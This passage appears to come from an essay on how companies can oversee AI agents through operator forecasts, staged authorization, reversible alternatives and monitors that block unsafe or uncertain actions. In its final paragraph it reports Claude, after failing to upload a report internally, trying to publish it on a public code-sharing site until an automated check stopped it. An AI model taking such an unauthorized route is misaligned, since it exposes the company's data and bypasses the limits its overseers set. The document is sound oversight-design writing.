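Specific questions work best for familiar actions, because someone has to know what to ask. Once the company has discovered the nightly job, it can ask about the backup before every bulk deletion. For an unfamiliar action, such as moving the database to another provider, people may not know the right questions yet. The operator should then write an open forecast, which at least gives them a chance to think of an effect nobody else has considered. For both kinds of action, the company can choose from operators who have already qualified.

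The company can keep the number of forecasts low by asking for one per decision instead of one per command. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* points out that several tool calls may carry out a single decision, so a new call needs no new approval if it stays within what the user approved. Moving a database might take 300 commands, but the operator could forecast the effects of the whole move and approve firm limits on what those commands may touch.

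### What to do after a bad or uncertain forecast

If a preview shows that a forecast was wrong, the operator should find out why before trying again, not just correct the number. Unlimited attempts would let operators pass by guessing.

Operators must also be able to answer "I don't know". Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that distinguishes actions that break the user's rules from actions for which it lacks evidence, and in their test the software blocked both. With one agent, this cut the share of runs in which an unsafe action took effect from 43.3% to 5.0%, though the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks. A company can likewise hold an action when the operator is unsure, but the best next step depends on what the operator is unsure about.

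A smaller trial helps when the company can divide the action into parts. If the agent first deleted only 20 customer records, the operator could check the backup the next morning and discover the nightly job after losing 20 records instead of 12,000. But a small trial can easily miss a rare problem. If 1% of customers pay by annual invoice, a random sample of 20 has an 82% chance of including none of them. It would be better to let the agent look up how the customers pay before it deletes anything. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* calls this staged authorization, in which a person allows limited exploration first and decides separately about further access.

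If the operator lacks a fact that somebody else may know, the company should ask a second reviewer who is likely to know it, such as a colleague in billing or the person who maintains the backup.

Sometimes the agent can achieve the same purpose reversibly. It could mark the customers as inactive, or save a separate copy of their records that the nightly job won't touch. Someone should test that copy before the deletion by restoring a few records from it. The operator then doesn't have to foresee every consequence, because the company can recover from most of them. This doesn't help with disclosures, because the company can't undo them once the auditor has seen the raw invoices.

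If none of these is possible and the harm could be severe, the operator should refuse. The company should review refusals as well as approvals, because an operator can easily avoid mistakes by refusing every difficult action. The operator should also tell the agent whether it may try another way. In one case at Anthropic, Claude couldn't upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The automated check blocked it and prompted the user to decide what to do next.
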